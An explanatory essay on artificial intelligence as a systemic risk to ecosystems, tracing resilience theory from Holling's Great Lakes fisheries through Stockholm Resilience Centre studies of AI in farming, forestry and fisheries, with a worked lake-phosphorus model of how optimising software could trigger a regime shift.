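# AI as a systemic risk: analyses from resilience and sustainability science

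## Resilience, systemic risk and the kinds of AI at issue

Resilience science studies how ecosystems, and the societies that depend on them, cope with disturbance, such as why some fisheries recover from a run of bad years and others never do. Some researchers in this field argue that artificial intelligence (AI) can create systemic risk by automating decisions about land, sea and infrastructure, by making many farmers, firms or agencies behave alike, and by speeding the spread of failures and false information. Many of them work at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, part of Stockholm University, and others at the Beijer Institute of Ecological Economics, part of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences.

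Their argument extends ideas that ecologists worked out for lakes and forests decades ago, and it is hard to judge without those ideas.

### A fishery that looked healthy

The idea of resilience entered ecology largely through *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, a review article by the University of British Columbia ecologist C. S. Holling (1973). One of its cases is the lake trout of Lake Michigan. From 1898 to 1940, boats landed around six million pounds of trout a year, with some fluctuation. Catches then rose noticeably for four years. After that the trout stopped reproducing, and by the 1950s they were close to extinction.

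The trigger was probably the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that spread through the Great Lakes after engineers built the Welland Canal, which lets ships bypass Niagara Falls. But the lake held very few lampreys when the trout collapsed. Drawing on earlier fisheries research, Holling argued that fishing had already brought the stock close to collapse. The catch was probably the most the trout could sustain, so even a few extra deaths were too many. Fishing also tends to leave a stock with younger fish, and such a stock can reach a point where slightly higher mortality starts a collapse. Four decades of good catches had hidden this danger. "If it had not been the lamprey, it would have been something else," Holling wrote, listing a change in climate, water chemistry or competing species as candidates.

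That last claim is an inference, because nobody can rerun Lake Michigan without the lamprey. Holling admitted that his cases were a biased sample, that some badly disturbed ecosystems do recover, and that catch records exaggerate how sudden a decline was. His better evidence is that Lake Erie herring and Lake Huron whitefish, both fished intensively before 1930, did not return to their earlier numbers after fishing eased. The herring had declined in the early 1920s, before the worst of the pollution. If each population had only one stable level, it should have returned to that level.

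### Two meanings of resilience

Holling pictured such a system as a bowl with a slice cut out of one side. The state of the lake moves inside the bowl and spirals back to the bottom after a small push, but a large push sends it out through the gap. Holling used the term "domain of attraction" for the set of states from which the lake returns. Ecologists now call a move from one domain to another a "regime shift", which is a large, lasting and often hard-to-reverse change in how an ecosystem works.

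Holling then separated two properties that earlier work had treated as one. Stability was a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system was more stable the faster it returned and the less it fluctuated. Resilience was the ability to absorb change and persist while keeping the same relationships among its populations. In later work, including *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996), he called the quick return "engineering resilience" and the persistence "ecological resilience".

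Let K be the number of trout at which the stock settles, and let A be a lower threshold below which deaths exceed births and the stock dies out. After a small disturbance, the gap between the stock and K shrinks roughly as e^(−λt), where t is time. A large λ means the stock returns quickly, so its engineering resilience is high. Ecological resilience depends on the distance from K down to A. Because λ reflects only how births and deaths respond to small changes close to K, a manager who watches the stock recover from small disturbances year after year learns little about where A lies.

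Holling proposed measuring ecological resilience by the area of the domain of attraction and by the height of the lowest point on the bowl's rim above the bottom. He conceded that either measure would take far more knowledge of an ecosystem than anyone usually has. Even without these measurements, the practical warning is that a policy that keeps the catch steady at its maximum can lower the rim while the ball stays at the bottom. Holling thought the Great Lakes fisheries were especially prone to this because the lakes are fairly uniform and sheltered from climate extremes, and their fish populations had little history of large swings.

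Resilience has since acquired a wider meaning: the capacity of a system to absorb disturbance and reorganise while keeping its essential functions. This definition suits cities and economies better than Holling's did, but it leaves open which functions are essential. Tamberg, Heitzig and Donges (2021), in *A modeler's guide to studying the resilience of social-technical-environmental systems*, suggest that anyone who uses the word should answer four questions: which system, which feature of it should last, against what influence, and by what response. They stress that the feature that should last is the observer's choice, not an objective fact about the system. They also ask for an acceptable recovery time. A biologist may count a fish stock as resilient if it recovers fifty years after a collapse, but that is too late for someone who has invested in boats. Critics of resilience thinking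 have emphasised this openness. The claim that "AI lowers resilience" therefore means very little until the speaker names the function, the disturbance and the period.

### People, slow change and spare parts

A social-ecological system is people, institutions and ecosystems treated as one system whose parts shape each other. *Ecological resilience* (2016), an entry on the US Geological Survey's website, describes resilience as a property of "complex systems of people and nature" that is easier to recognise after its loss than to predict. The collapse in Lake Michigan makes most sense in these terms, because the size of the trout stock influenced how people fished, and their fishing changed the stock. A description of only the trout and the lampreys would leave out the fishing fleet, the buyers who wanted trout and the engineers who dug the canal.

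Nobody saw the danger partly because people watched the yearly catch, while the age structure of the stock mattered more and had shifted gradually. Age structure is a slow variable, a quantity that changes over years or decades and determines how close a system is to a regime shift. Nutrients in lake sediment are another. Holling noted that when towns diverted their sewage away from a lake they had polluted, the lake improved only gradually because nutrients had built up in the sediment. Soil phosphorus is the usual example from farmland.

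A system has redundancy when several parts can perform the same function, so that one can replace another. Two earlier ecologists, Charles Elton and Robert MacArthur, had argued that a food web with many links is more stable than one with few, because energy and nutrients can take another route when a species becomes rare. Holling contrasted this with Robert May's mathematical result that complex systems assembled at random are generally less stable than simple ones. Real food webs have evolved and are far from random, so Elton and MacArthur may still be right about them. Even so, redundancy does not guarantee that a replacement will be available. Herring and whitefish could have replaced the trout in Lake Michigan's catch, but they declined in much the same way. A substitute helps only if it responds differently to the same disturbance, and ecologists call this variation response diversity.

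### From a lake to systemic risk

A collapse confined to one lake is a local disaster, but the canal made a wider one possible. It joined waters that a waterfall had kept apart, and lampreys spread through it. Holling reported steep declines in trout and several other species across all the Great Lakes, caused by varying combinations of fishing, pollution and invading species.

Systemic risk arises from interactions among connected parts and can spread through the whole system. The OECD's *Systemic Thinking for Policy Making* identifies this origin in interactions as its distinguishing feature, which is why some authors prefer the name "network risk". An inspector who checks each bank or lake separately can therefore miss it. Governments came to take systemic risk seriously after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

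Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021) applied the concept of systemic risk to AI in *Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, a Beijer Institute discussion paper. They define systemic risks as those that grow out of complex interactions among humans, machines and the environment, and that could lead to disruptions that spread through these systems by contagion. They credit the idea to *The Emergence of Global Systemic Risk*, a 2015 review by Centeno and others, and to Helbing's 2013 *Nature* article, *Globally networked risks and how to respond*. Helbing argued that tightly connected global networks can fail without an outside shock, even when the people in charge are skilled, well informed and doing their best.

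Helbing's claim goes further than the trout example, where the invader came from outside. For AI, it implies that managing every component well may not be enough. Galaz and colleagues imagine a regional network of well-run farms, connected by sensors, in which a disturbance still travels from link to link and grows until it reaches the region's food supply. Helbing and others derive this possibility from the general behaviour of networks. A general theory cannot settle whether a particular network of farms behaves this way, because that depends on how tightly the farms are connected and what passes between them.

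The 2021 definition also does not quite fit how Galaz and colleagues use it. Two of their five categories of concern, algorithmic bias and unequal access, can do harm without anything spreading. Bad advice to one smallholder, for example, may harm only that smallholder. The harm becomes systemic when thousands of farms take the same bad advice, or when losses on some farms bring down others. Galaz and colleagues define risk as a measure of the probability and severity of adverse effects, but acknowledge that many of the risks they discuss are tentative and hard to quantify. In practice, they often use "risk" to mean a mechanism that someone should look for, without giving it a probability.

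Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) use a broader definition in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment for the German Informatics Society. Their definition covers harms that emerge across sectors, propagate through feedbacks and have nonlinear, inequitable and potentially irreversible effects. Inequity deserves attention in its own right, but a disruption can spread whether or not its burdens fall evenly. The narrower 2021 definition is also easier to test.

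### Which AI?

Schön and colleagues note that the term "AI" has no clear definition. They limit their scope to large deep-learning systems, such as language models and other generative AI, but one of their three case studies is agriculture, where much of the AI in use consists of smaller models built for a single task. Galaz and colleagues use "machine intelligence" for anything that relies on machine learning, which includes both weeding robots and fake social media accounts. These systems affect ecosystems in different ways, so evidence about one is often weak evidence about another.

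Predictive models and automated control are the kinds of AI most directly involved in managing land and water. A model trained on records of weather, yields, catches or electricity demand makes a forecast, and a person or a machine acts on it. Galaz and colleagues mention neural networks that predict extreme weather, tools that help farmers fit planting to local conditions, and machines that sow and weed by themselves. Managers of forests, fisheries and power grids have similar uses for these systems. Holling's worry applies to them almost unchanged, since they can raise the output of one crop or one fish while a slow variable they were not set up to track gets worse. Galaz and colleagues also point out that a model built on past ecological conditions may fail as the climate moves away from them.

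Recommender systems, which choose what each user of a platform sees, and generative systems used to write articles or produce images affect ecosystems indirectly, by influencing what voters, consumers and officials believe about, say, a wildfire or a carbon tax. This makes the causal chain longer and harder to establish. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, Galaz and colleagues wrote mainly about "social bots", automated accounts that post at volume, and acknowledged that machine learning's role in climate misinformation was poorly understood.

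General-purpose models can do many tasks they were not specifically designed for. An agent is a program, usually built on such a model, that pursues a goal over many steps by operating other software, for example to write and run code, send messages or place orders. An agent might buy fertiliser for a cooperative or change the settings of a pumping station. The distinctive concern is that many users depend on a few models. Schön and colleagues point to the small number of datasets and frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) that dominate the field. A flaw in one of those models could appear in a farm advice tool, a news service and a port's scheduling software at once. The boundaries between kinds of AI are loose. A chatbot that tells a farmer when to spray is a general-purpose model doing a predictive model's work, and the argument concerns the work a system does, whatever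 its type.

### Why the electricity bill is a separate matter

AI also uses energy, water and land directly. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report by Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026), estimates these burdens from the electricity that data centres consume. It puts that consumption at 448 terawatt-hours in 2025 and AI's share at about 20 per cent, or roughly 90 terawatt-hours. The full 448 terawatt-hours had an estimated carbon footprint of 189 million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, a water footprint of 4.5 trillion litres and a land footprint of 6,900 square kilometres. These footprints cover electricity generation for all computing, so they are too high for AI alone, and they exclude the water that cools the servers. Consumption is projected to reach 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, with AI's share rising to 40 per cent. The burden also depends on the type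 of system. A typical chatbot query uses about 200 times as much energy as a simple text classification, such as spam filtering.

Galaz and colleagues set this footprint aside at the outset, and Schön and colleagues define systemic environmental risks as arising mainly from AI's integration into society and infrastructure rather than from its direct use of resources. They also call the direct impacts "necessary conditions" for the systemic ones, which seems too strong. Suppose every trout boat on Lake Michigan had followed the same forecasting model, and the model had run on electricity with no emissions and no demand for water or land. If it had steered the fleet towards the highest steady catch, the boats would still have taken too many of the older fish, and the stock would still have moved closer to A. Any error in the forecast would have misled all the boats in the same season. The damage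 would have come from the decisions, and a model that cost nothing to run might well have done more damage because more boats would have used it.

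## What the Stockholm researchers counted and concluded

Victor Galaz, an associate professor at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, was writing about technology and the environment well before the 2021 discussion paper on machine intelligence. In 2014 he published the book *Global Environmental Governance, Technology and Politics: The Anthropocene Gap*. The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the present age, in which human activity has become a major force on the whole planet. The gap is between that change and what political institutions manage to do about it. In the 2021 paper, Galaz and colleagues cited the book for the point that machines now interact with ecosystems and the climate as well as with people and one another.

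### A machine for keeping places wild

In 2017 Bradley Cantrell, Laura Martin and Erle Ellis asked in the journal *Trends in Ecology and Evolution* whether a deep-learning system could keep a place wild without people intervening. Their "wildness creator" would sense its surroundings, act on them through physical equipment, counter every form of human influence and learn which methods worked best. The system was only a concept, but conservationists already used partly automated tools to re-seed land and remove invasive species.

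Galaz and Mouazen (2017) replied with a two-page letter, *"New Wilderness" Requires Algorithmic Transparency*. They argued, among other things, that choosing a conservation goal means choosing between values, a point the research blog Inhabiting the Anthropocene took up in *Designing Autonomy* (2017). Some conservationists want to save rare species, while others want to keep common ones abundant, get the most benefit for people or preserve a particular mix of species, and no measurement can decide between these goals. The blog contrasts a nature reserve with a driverless car, whose destination and rules are clear from the start. In a reserve, somebody would have to decide whether the machine may cull a species that has become too common. Ellis, Cantrell and Martin (2017) answered the letter in the same issue with *Transparency and Control of Autonomous Wildness*.

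The point about goals also applies to ordinary farm software. A program that raises the yield of one crop reflects a decision about what the land is for, and the farmer who buys it may never see that decision written down.

### From two workshops to one article

By 2021 the subject had changed from one imagined reserve to working farms, forests and fish pens. The new study was based on two expert workshops held in 2019, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Increased use of AI can create new sustainability risks* (2021). It appeared first as the Beijer discussion paper and then in the journal *Technology in Society* as *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021).

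Only some of the fifteen authors worked in Stockholm. The sociologist Miguel Centeno and two others came from Princeton University, whose research group on global systemic risk helped coordinate the project and supplied much of its idea of contagion. Seth Baum came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation as a whole. In the institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Systemic Risks, and Sustainability*, he wrote that it had participated in a project that Galaz led with the Princeton group. Other authors worked on agricultural data, law, engineering and ecology.

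The study reviewed earlier research and made its own counts of companies, their data policies and words in AI ethics documents. Unless the text names another source, the figures below come from the discussion paper, whose supplement describes the methods. They may not match the journal version exactly. For example, the discussion paper's funding data run from 2007 to 2019, while Baum gives the article's period as 2007 to 2020.

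### A map of 339 companies

Galaz and colleagues ran about 2,000 web searches between July 2018 and February 2020 to find out where AI was entering the management of land and sea. They combined English keywords such as "precision forestry", "robotics" and "venture capital", then read industry reports to find companies the searches had missed. This produced 424 names. They removed 48 organisations that did not fit, such as universities and research institutes, and 37 companies for which they could find no working email address. Of the remaining 339, 275 served farming, 53 served aquaculture and other marine industries, and 11 served forestry.

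The email rule made sense for a survey that the team planned to send out, but not for a map, since a company whose email address no longer works may still sell drones. The team says it selected companies with an explicit use of data analytics and machine intelligence, but the two exclusion rules account for all 85 companies cut between 424 and 339, so none was cut for lacking it. The final list includes makers of sensors, drones and connected equipment, and the team classed 59 of the farming companies as "other/undefined". These are companies applying AI, sensors or robotics, and calling all 339 of them AI companies would be an overstatement.

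The team looked up each company's funding in Crunchbase, a commercial database of investments, and found figures for 177 companies, or 52 per cent. The United States had the most companies, but China had the most funding, almost three and a half times the American total, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which puts investment across all countries at $8.5 billion. That sum probably understates funding for the full list, because nearly half the companies have no figure. It also overstates spending on AI, because it covers all of a company's recorded funding, including loans and grants. The searches in English may have missed smaller Chinese firms, which would help explain why China leads in funding but not in number of companies.

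Galaz told the Stockholm Resilience Centre that the most rapid development was in farming. The company count shows only that farming had by far the most companies, since a single list cannot show growth. For growth, the discussion paper relies on outside figures, including an estimate that venture capital investment in agricultural technology had risen by 80 per cent a year since 2012.

A count of specialist companies also misses manufacturers that add deep learning to technology they already sell, and Galaz and colleagues acknowledge that much of AI's spread happens this way. The map doesn't show how many customers each company has, and it has no data on use, harm or cause. Researchers who want to know whether AI is changing how people manage land would have to record which farms use it and whether the farmers follow its advice. Finding out whether it does harm would require measurements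 of soil, water or catches from before and after its adoption, and a comparison with similar farms that did without it. The map can help researchers decide where to start such studies.

### Few policies and few words about nature

The survey could have filled part of this gap. In 2020 the team sent all 339 companies eleven questions about data privacy, cybersecurity, transparency and their use of machine intelligence. Only 32 replied, and nine of those declined to take part. The reported response rate of 9.4 per cent includes the refusals; counting only the 23 completed surveys, it is about 7 per cent.

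The team checked the companies' websites instead. It found public data principles, policies or practices at 46 of the 339 companies, or 14 per cent. Another 285 had a website without any, and eight had no working website. But 44 of the 46 had only a privacy policy, which explained what the company did with its users' personal data. One company had signed a set of data principles, and one had published its data practices. The number of companies that publicly commit to handling farm or forest data responsibly is therefore closer to two than to 46.

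The rest were not necessarily careless, since a company can put its promises in contracts that outsiders never see. The survey was also meant to explore whether bias and unfair treatment were a problem in these industries. A search for policies cannot answer that, because a company with an excellent privacy policy may still sell bad advice about fertiliser.

The researchers counted words in 186 documents. They started from a database of 255 AI governance initiatives kept by the British foundation Nesta, left out 73 that were unavailable or irrelevant, and added four they considered important, including the ethical principles of Google and Intel. The documents mentioned climate change, biodiversity, farming, forests, oceans or environmental sustainability much less often than they used words such as "transparency", "accountability" and "bias". The researchers had to code "sustainability" separately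 where it meant something else, such as lasting cybersecurity.

The comparison is somewhat lopsided. Anyone writing general principles for AI has reason to use "transparency" often and little reason to use "fish". A rule that makes developers answer for the damage they cause would cover a polluted river without mentioning rivers, and Galaz and colleagues accept that many principles on bias and transparency also apply to their concerns. Mentions of the environment may also be superficial. Still, 186 documents are enough to support the modest conclusion that, up to about 2020, people who wrote principles for AI seldom had ecosystems in mind. The count doesn't show whether this omission led to any damage, and it predates the generative AI boom.

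### Five risks, then four

None of the three counts tests the risks named in the article's title. Those risks come from the literature review, and the evidence for them varies.

The first group is algorithmic bias and "allocative harms", which occur when certain people or groups miss out on resources or opportunities. The second is unequal access. Larger farms gain most from automation because they can spread its fixed costs over more land. Galaz and colleagues argue that giving everyone access would not solve the problem, because equipment makers that collect farm data could use it to lock farmers into poor contracts or charge some of them more. They raise the same concern about small-scale fishing, which employs an estimated 37 million people, and small forestry businesses, which employ about 41 million. These figures are for people who might be exposed, and nobody has counted how many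 of them AI has affected.

Another category covers cascading failures and outside attacks, and another covers the loss of resilience through the pursuit of efficiency. These two are closest to the ecological ideas the group started from. Baum's summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute gives most weight to bias, cascades and cyberattack. He points out that AI could concentrate environmental analysis in a few companies, so that a small disturbance in one would reach further. He also notes that AI systems struggle to learn from what generations of farmers know about their land. That was fair in 2021. Language models have since made written knowledge much easier to use, but much local knowledge exists only in conversation and practice.

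The discussion paper has a fifth category, false and misleading information about climate and the environment, which is not among the four in the published abstract. It may have been dropped because the journal version concentrates on farming, forestry and marine industries, where social media fits poorly. The evidence was also thin. The discussion paper urges caution about the two studies it cites on automated accounts because neither had been peer reviewed. Galaz returned to the subject in a separate report on AI and misinformation in 2023.

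### Three ways for good software to give bad advice

Bias is the risk that Galaz and colleagues break down most carefully. They distinguish three forms.

Training data bias arises when a model learns from poor, limited or one-sided data. A crop-advice system built for a region where few farms keep records may recommend the wrong practices to smallholders, who then struggle to get high and steady yields. The Stockholm researchers suggest checking the advice against local knowledge and expert opinion before farmers rely on it.

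Transfer context bias arises when people use a model somewhere it does not fit. A system that works on a large farm with plenty of sensors may mislead the owner of a small one. The researchers' real-world example is from forestry, where models developed in Australia for monitoring forests and estimating stored carbon caused controversy when they were transferred to Indonesia. The researchers describe the link to transfer bias as tentative and do not say whether the models used machine learning, though the mistake would be much the same without it.

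Interpretation bias occurs when a user draws a conclusion that the output does not support, which can happen even when the data and the setting are right. Many farmers, for instance, use precision equipment to put more nitrogen fertiliser on the low-yielding parts of rain-fed fields, hoping to raise yields, when less would be appropriate. If those patches yield little because they are dry, extra nitrogen will not help the crop and may wash into streams.

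The distinction is useful because each problem calls for a different remedy. More data would improve the smallholders' crop adviser, whereas the farmer in the nitrogen case already has an accurate map and needs help reading it. The examples are uneven as evidence. The nitrogen case describes something farmers do, the Indonesian case records a dispute, and the smallholder case is a possibility. None includes a measurement of damage or shows harm spreading.

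### A warning and an invitation

Galaz published two very different works on AI in 2025. One is his own book, *Dark Machines* (Routledge), written mainly for students and researchers. In the Beijer Institute's *New book* (2025), he complained that discussions of AI and sustainability were "highly simplistic" and neglected power, politics and the complexity of the living planet. In the book, Galaz treats the hope that AI will rescue the climate as naive and dangerous, and warns instead of faster discrimination, automated inequality and a wider spread of falsehoods. He also covers two subjects that the 2021 article set aside, misinformation and AI's use of energy, water and materials.

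The other work, *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025), has the opposite emphasis. It calls responsible uses of AI in sustainability research an urgent necessity and an opportunity that the world must not miss. The project began with a two-day workshop in Stockholm in January 2025, and the Centre and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research launched the report that November. Its 29 authors include two employees of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. The report covers eight areas, including oceans, fresh water, cities and interconnected shocks.

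The paper's main new evidence is another count, this time of the AI methods used in sustainability research. The researchers searched for articles published between 2020 and 2024 that combined AI with sustainability topics, and found 21,648 after removing duplicates. They read the titles and abstracts of the 1,670 most cited and used an AI screening tool on the rest, which left 8,504. A language model then identified the methods in each abstract. It could classify 5,603 articles, of which 2,381 used older machine learning, 2,163 used deep learning for specific tasks and 1,059 used newer methods such as generative AI. When the researchers checked 100 articles by hand, they agreed with the model's categories in 88 per cent of cases.

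The count shows that many researchers use AI, most of them without chatbots. It does not show that AI improved their research, because the authors did not formally assess the articles' quality. The 2021 company map had a similar weakness, since its long list of firms was not evidence of harm.

The geographic counts are more useful. The United States appears 2,548 times among the places studied and the addresses of the leading authors, and China 2,286 times. Neither Niger, whose population may double by 2054, nor Tuvalu, a low-lying island state exposed to rising seas, appears at all. Models built from this research will often have to be used far from where their data was collected, which can lead to transfer bias. The researchers chose the search terms and worked from abstracts, so the size of the gap is more reliable than the exact numbers.

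Individual examples are better evidence of the opportunity. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration uses machine learning to forecast harmful algal blooms in places such as Lake Erie, based on water temperature, nutrient levels, wind and satellite readings. The software tracks gradual changes in nutrients that lake managers can easily miss. Galaz and colleagues also report disappointments. One team used a language model to collect information from Wikipedia on the effects of more than 22,000 disasters, but the result was no better than existing databases.

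The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Humanity needs to scale up the good AI solutions for our planet* presents the book and the project side by side. In it, Galaz says that people can let AI speed up the loss of resilience or act to redirect it. On this view, the warning about AI and the invitation to use it are consistent, because the outcome depends on who steers the technology and how. The two works also deal largely with different uses of AI. The report covers AI as a research method and deliberately leaves out direct applications, while the earlier warnings were mostly about systems that run farms, fisheries and media platforms. Using a neural network to look for a tipping point, for example, need not make any plantation more uniform.

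That separation is only partial, because the report also covers AI-assisted decisions. Once an agency sets fishing quotas from a forecast, the forecast is part of managing the fishery, and Holling's worry about steady catches applies again. The report's chapter on risk, by Segun, Galaz and Schewenius, barely deals with this. It covers AI's environmental footprint, gaps in data, false statements by language models and, in places almost word for word, the same three forms of bias as in 2021. The researchers say that their list is not exhaustive, but it has no headings for cascading failures or the trade-off between efficiency and resilience, the two items that most clearly set the 2021 work apart from ordinary AI ethics.

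### Google's part in the report

The authors disclose their ties to Google. Google DeepMind paid for the workshop, travel, research assistance and design. Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, supports four of the authors, including both editors, and another author received grants from Google Research between 2020 and 2024. Two more are DeepMind employees, so seven of the 29 authors have ties to Google. These two employees were the first two authors of the chapter that explains AI methods, and one of them also worked on the summary, conclusions and recommendations. A third DeepMind employee helped review the final version. The authors state that the views are their own and not their organisations' official policies.

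The Centre's shorter accounts say less about Google DeepMind's role than the full report does. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Responsible AI can help science tackle the planetary crises* (2025) credits the report to the Centre and the Potsdam Institute, and its funding note mentions Google.org and the Beijer Institute but not DeepMind's contribution. Its list of authors omits the two DeepMind employees, although it quotes one of them as a contributor to two chapters. The Centre's page for *AI for a planet under pressure* lists both employees, but its suggested citation omits Google DeepMind, which the full report's citation includes. These omissions may be editing errors.

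None of this shows that Google changed a conclusion. Several of the report's success stories are Google's, including a DeepMind system that cut the energy used to cool the company's data centres, but the risk chapter also covers toxic electronic waste, emissions and AI's strain on scarce water. The report's judgement that AI has vast potential comes from experts invited by the editors, some of whom have a stake in the answer. It would be more convincing if a group without such ties reached it too. The arrangement does not seem to have softened Galaz's own criticism of the industry. In August 2025, as the report neared completion, he told the Beijer Institute that self-regulation should be replaced by legal and economic measures that push AI companies, which would include Google, to measure and cut their footprint.

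## Theory: fast automated decisions and slow ecological change

The warning about efficiency and resilience takes up about a page of the 2021 discussion paper, and much of its support predates modern AI. Galaz and colleagues write that optimising land or sea for a small set of goods, such as one crop, "is known to undermine system functioning and resilience" in the long run, though they accept that efficient use of resources is not dangerous in itself. They cite a 1996 article by Holling and the conservation biologist Gary Meffe for the claim about optimising, so the case about AI depends first on how well that older theory holds up.

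### How steady output makes a system fragile

Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, described how initially successful management can lead to a regime shift. An agency that wants a reliable supply of timber, fish or meat suppresses whatever makes the supply fluctuate. Output rises, and industries invest on the assumption that it will stay high. Meanwhile, slow variables drift because nobody is managing them, until a drought or pest that the system would once have absorbed causes the shift.

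The clearest example of the mechanism is grazing in eastern and southern Africa, which Holling described in his 1996 essay on the two meanings of resilience. Herds of wild grazers used to feed intensely in one place and then leave it to recover. The most productive grasses, which the animals preferred, kept most of their growth above ground and were vulnerable to drought. Other grasses had deep roots and protected the soil's ability to hold water. Each burst of grazing set back the productive grasses and gave the deep-rooted ones a temporary advantage. Ranchers then kept cattle at a steady, moderate density, which gave the productive grasses a permanent advantage. The land yielded more for a while, but the deep-rooted grasses dwindled, and a drought could turn the pasture into shrubland.

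The forests of eastern Canada show how dependence builds up. In the 1950s and 1960s, foresters sprayed insecticide against the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that strips conifers of their needles. This saved enough trees for the pulp industry to build more mills. It also left a moderate infestation across large areas of ageing forest. The mills needed those trees, and an outbreak could have killed more of them than any before it.

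*The Pathology of Command and Control* (Cox 2016) turned the theory into a diagram of causes and effects, combining Holling and Meffe's account with those of the political scientist James Scott and the anthropologist James Acheson. The combined version includes damage that can occur without slow change, when a standard method suits local conditions badly. It also describes how managers get stuck treating each new symptom with another technical fix. In one of Scott's examples, German foresters planted a single species of conifer for timber. When the birds that nested in hollow trees disappeared, the foresters put up nest boxes, and schoolchildren tended ant colonies that the foresters had raised and moved into the forest.

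Taken literally, the theory implies that all successful control ends in collapse. Holling doubted this and found a counterexample in warm-blooded animals. In data he collected, the range of internal temperatures that animals can survive was about 40 degrees Celsius wide for cold-blooded land animals, 30 for cold-blooded water animals and 20 for birds and mammals, which regulate their temperature tightly. Tighter control went with a narrower margin for survival, yet birds and mammals have flourished. Holling attributed this to their use of five overlapping mechanisms, none of them very efficient, and to their steady internal temperature, which lets the whole animal live in more places. The comparison is only suggestive, since these groups differ in many other ways. But it shifts attention from whether people control an ecosystem to how they do it, and whether they have a second method if the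 first fails.

Holling and Meffe accordingly proposed a "Golden Rule" that managers should "retain critical types and ranges of natural variation", which did not mean giving up control. The rule is difficult to follow because managers have to know which types are critical before the system has lost them.

### A lake that looks clear until it turns

A small, widely used model shows how the drift can go unnoticed. Let x be the amount of phosphorus in a lake's water and a the rate at which phosphorus flows in, both in scaled units. Then

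dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²).

The term bx is the phosphorus that leaves through the outlet or settles into the mud. The last term is the phosphorus that returns from the mud to the water. It is tiny when x is small, then rises steeply and levels off as x increases. Phosphorus feeds algae, so the water is clear when x is low and murky when x is high.

With b = 0.52, the lake has a clear state until a reaches about 0.074, where x is about 0.31. Beyond that, inflow and recycling exceed losses, and x climbs to about 1.44. Cutting a back to 0.07 does not restore the clear state, because the mud now releases so much phosphorus. Clear water returns only when a falls below about 0.020.

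| Inflow a | x in the clear state | x above which the lake turns murky | Rate of return to the clear state (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 0.050 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 0.070 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.073 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

The third column gives the threshold, like A in the trout example, except that here the lake tips if it rises above the threshold. As a rises, the clear state and the threshold move closer together, so a smaller shock can tip the lake.

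Suppose software sets the fertiliser rates on the surrounding farms. It is programmed to maximise the harvest while keeping x below 0.5, and it checks x once a season. Phosphorus builds up in the soil and raises a by 0.001 each season. This moves the clear state by less than 0.003 a season at a = 0.03, and by about 0.01 at a = 0.07. A wet spring could easily change x by more than that. Season after season, x is well under the limit, so the software can keep recommending more fertiliser.

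A plot of forty years of readings would give some warning, because x more than quadruples as a rises from 0.03 to the threshold. But the level of x does not show where the threshold is. The limit of 0.5 does not protect the lake either, because the clear lake can never settle above 0.31. By the time x reaches 0.5, the lake is already leaving its clear state, and a would have to fall below 0.06 to stop the shift.

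Real lakes may not behave this way. If b is above about 0.65, the model has no threshold and x rises smoothly with a. If b is 0.50, only 4 per cent lower than in the example, the clear state ends at a = 0.067, and the murky state then lasts as long as any phosphorus flows in. The equation shows that a lake could change suddenly with little warning, but researchers need measurements to tell whether a particular lake is at risk.

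### What automation would add

The software in this example makes the same mistake Holling attributed to human managers. Automation could extend that mistake by shortening the time between decisions, treating each patch of a field separately and applying one method to many farms. Galaz and colleagues also expect that, because large farms gain most from automation, investment in it could indirectly encourage larger farms and simpler landscapes, with fewer kinds of crops and wild species. This prediction about economic incentives still has to be tested against field evidence.

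Automated systems also tend to optimize whatever their sensors measure. Tamberg and colleagues give the example of an aquarium in which the oxygen level drops to zero and then recovers. Someone who cares only about oxygen might call the system resilient, even though all the fish are dead. A farm system that measures yield, soil moisture and fuel use may not measure the soil's phosphorus store or the insects that eat pests.

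Leaving out biodiversity's effect on how an ecosystem functions can make a system look safer than it is. *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* compared two models of people harvesting a natural resource, one with this effect and one without. In the model without it, light harvesting led to a sustainable outcome from any starting point. Adding the effect removed that guarantee and reduced the number of combinations of productivity and harvesting that were sustainable. Software that learned from harvest records alone could therefore overestimate how much people can safely take.

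Decisions and their effects can also differ in scale, a mismatch that Graeme Cumming and colleagues examined in *Ecology and Society* in 2006. In the model lake, suppose a hundred farms each contribute 0.0005 to a, for a total of 0.05. If one farm increases its runoff by half, a barely changes, but shared software could prompt all hundred to do so in the same season, raising a to 0.075, just past the threshold. The lake would then take about a hundred seasons to change state, because x rises very slowly past 0.31 when a is barely above the threshold. For most of that time, returning to the old runoff would save the lake, but anyone judging the software by its first ten harvests would see no reason to do so.

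In the model, speed can help. Suppose *a* has just passed the threshold and the software detects the change when *x* is 0.35. If it can cut *a* to 0.07 immediately, the lake recovers, whereas a slower manager who waits until *x* is 0.5 has to cut *a* much further. A fast controller is useless only if it can't change *a* quickly, as when most of the phosphorus comes from soil that farmers have enriched for decades. The objective also matters, because the same software, at the same speed, would protect the lake if it were instructed to keep *a* below 0.06.

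People have made all these mistakes without AI, as the ranchers, the budworm sprayers and the German foresters show. Cox adds that neither private ownership nor local control is a solution. Companies can be as hierarchical as governments and simplify their forests in the same way, and communities of fishers or irrigators also choose technical fixes for symptoms. AI would matter if it made such mistakes easier to make, more widespread or harder to notice, but the theory cannot be used to estimate how often it does.

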